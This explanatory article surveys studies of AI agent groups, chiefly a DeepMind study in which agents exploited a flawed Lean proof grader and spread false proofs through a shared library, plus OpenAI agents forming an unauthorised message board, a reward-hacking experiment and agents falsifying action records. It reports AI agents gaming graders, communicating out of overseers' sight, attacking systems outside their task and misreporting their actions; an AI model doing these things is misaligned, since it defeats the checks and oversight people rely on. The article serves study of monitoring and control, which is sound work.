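Google DeepMind's paper "A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms" appeared on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library from the start. Whenever a proof passed the grader, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study.

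The instructions forbade cheating, with rejection as the penalty, but only the grader enforced this. Each problem also closed permanently after its first accepted proof, so if one agent cheated successfully, honest agents could no longer submit a proof for that problem.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, stuck on a hard problem, found a flaw that let false proofs pass the grader. The agent's false proofs entered the library, where other agents learned the method from them. By 12:43 the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

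| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

One agent that changed its mind reasoned that the threat of rejection looked like a bluff, because others had cheated without consequence. Vallinder and Hughes's donor game included a record of who behaved badly, whereas this library rewarded bad conduct by publishing it as a success.

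The opponents acted without being told to. One checked the library, realised that the proofs were empty, and wrote to three others that they had been "swindled". Another confirmed the flaw but declined to use it, posted a warning, reported the flaw and quit. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read the messages until after the run.

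The opponents could see the fraud but could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem, so the audit came too late to change the result. The cheating recurred in independent runs, which is stronger evidence than a single incident would be. But all the agents ran on the same model and had the same flawed grader, so the shares in the table may not apply elsewhere.

### What served as directory and as memory

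None of the three groups needed an Agent Card or a registry.

| | OpenAI's evaluation | German wiki | DeepMind's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | about 1,200 agents | 3,700 names | 100 agents |
| How agents found one another | traces in a shared service, then names on the board | names on public pages | board and direct messages provided by the researchers |
| Shared memory | messages and files on the board | wiki pages | library of accepted proofs |
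| Who else could read it | OpenAI staff | anyone | the researchers |

In the first two cases, agents used the same place to find one another, exchange messages and store what they had done. A message to one agent stayed where strangers could find it, so an agent could find a partner and read about its past work in one step.

Shared memory also made the groups less dependent on any one member. When the software reset an agent at OpenAI, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's practice of signing messages, without having met the agents that started it.

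The bakery's agent and the mill's agent each rely on their own notes about the other, but an agent that joined the board could build on a stranger's work after a few minutes of reading. Deleting the history between two agents would have made little difference to such a group. Deleting the shared record would probably have mattered more, though OpenAI's experience in July suggests that agents may soon start another.

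### Open channels or isolation

DeepMind's researchers argue that agents should have official channels that they will want to use and that people can monitor and audit. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they say that taking legitimate channels away only encourages agents to set up "unmonitored back-channels". They also want rules that the agents help to make, with penalties that grow for repeated offences. Here they draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

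In the study, the same channels carried both the cheat and the warnings. Without the library, the agents that opposed cheating could not have inspected the false proofs, but the method might also have spread more slowly. The study had no group of agents without channels, so it can't show which effect is larger.

The claim about back-channels has a similar weakness. The agents at OpenAI created a back-channel where they had no official one, but OpenAI suspects that they learned to look for partners by training with an official tool. If so, providing channels in some tasks may encourage agents to improvise them in others. Some tasks also require agents to work alone. ExploitGym, for example, is meant to measure what one agent can do, so an official message board would defeat its purpose.

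Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raises the broader worry that agents' own means of communication may make it easier for them to develop harmful goals. The incidents don't show whether this happens. At OpenAI, the board turned hundreds of separate attempts to cheat into one attack, but most of those agents probably wanted to cheat before they found the board.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the controlled comparison that the incidents lack. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 agents saw the same kind of record in 84 cases and never cheated,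 so the danger of a shared channel depends heavily on the model.

Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. Monitoring a channel is therefore not enough if agents can still see the cheats.

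Warnings worked better, which supports DeepMind's position. When agents could see one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. DeepMind's library in effect marked every proof as accepted, because it contained only proofs that the grader had accepted. The warnings there might have done more if someone had been able to withdraw the false proofs.

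OpenAI's plan combines the two approaches. In its report, OpenAI says that communication between agents isn't inherently a problem and that it will keep training models to work together through its official tool. It will run high-risk tasks in stricter isolation and use other models to check the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, is that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

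Monitoring also requires records that agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples they saw were small tests. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, which suggests that reading it is useful for now. They might become more careful if they learned that somebody was checking.

The incident doesn't show whether effective isolation would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents but its barriers failed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same impossible tasks to agents with no shared service, agents with only a monitored channel, and agents with both a monitored channel and a shared service they could misuse. Isolation might stop the agents from cooperating, but each could still try to cheat alone.

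The cases also don't show how common such coordination is. OpenAI's review found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady while its more serious forms increased sharply, but the review covered only one training run of one company's model. In preliminary tests, agents given the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task, so counting incidents in evaluations would overstate the risk from those products. The count would also miss any board that nobody has noticed. Outsiders could find the wiki posts because the site was public, but they could not see the board inside OpenAI's network.
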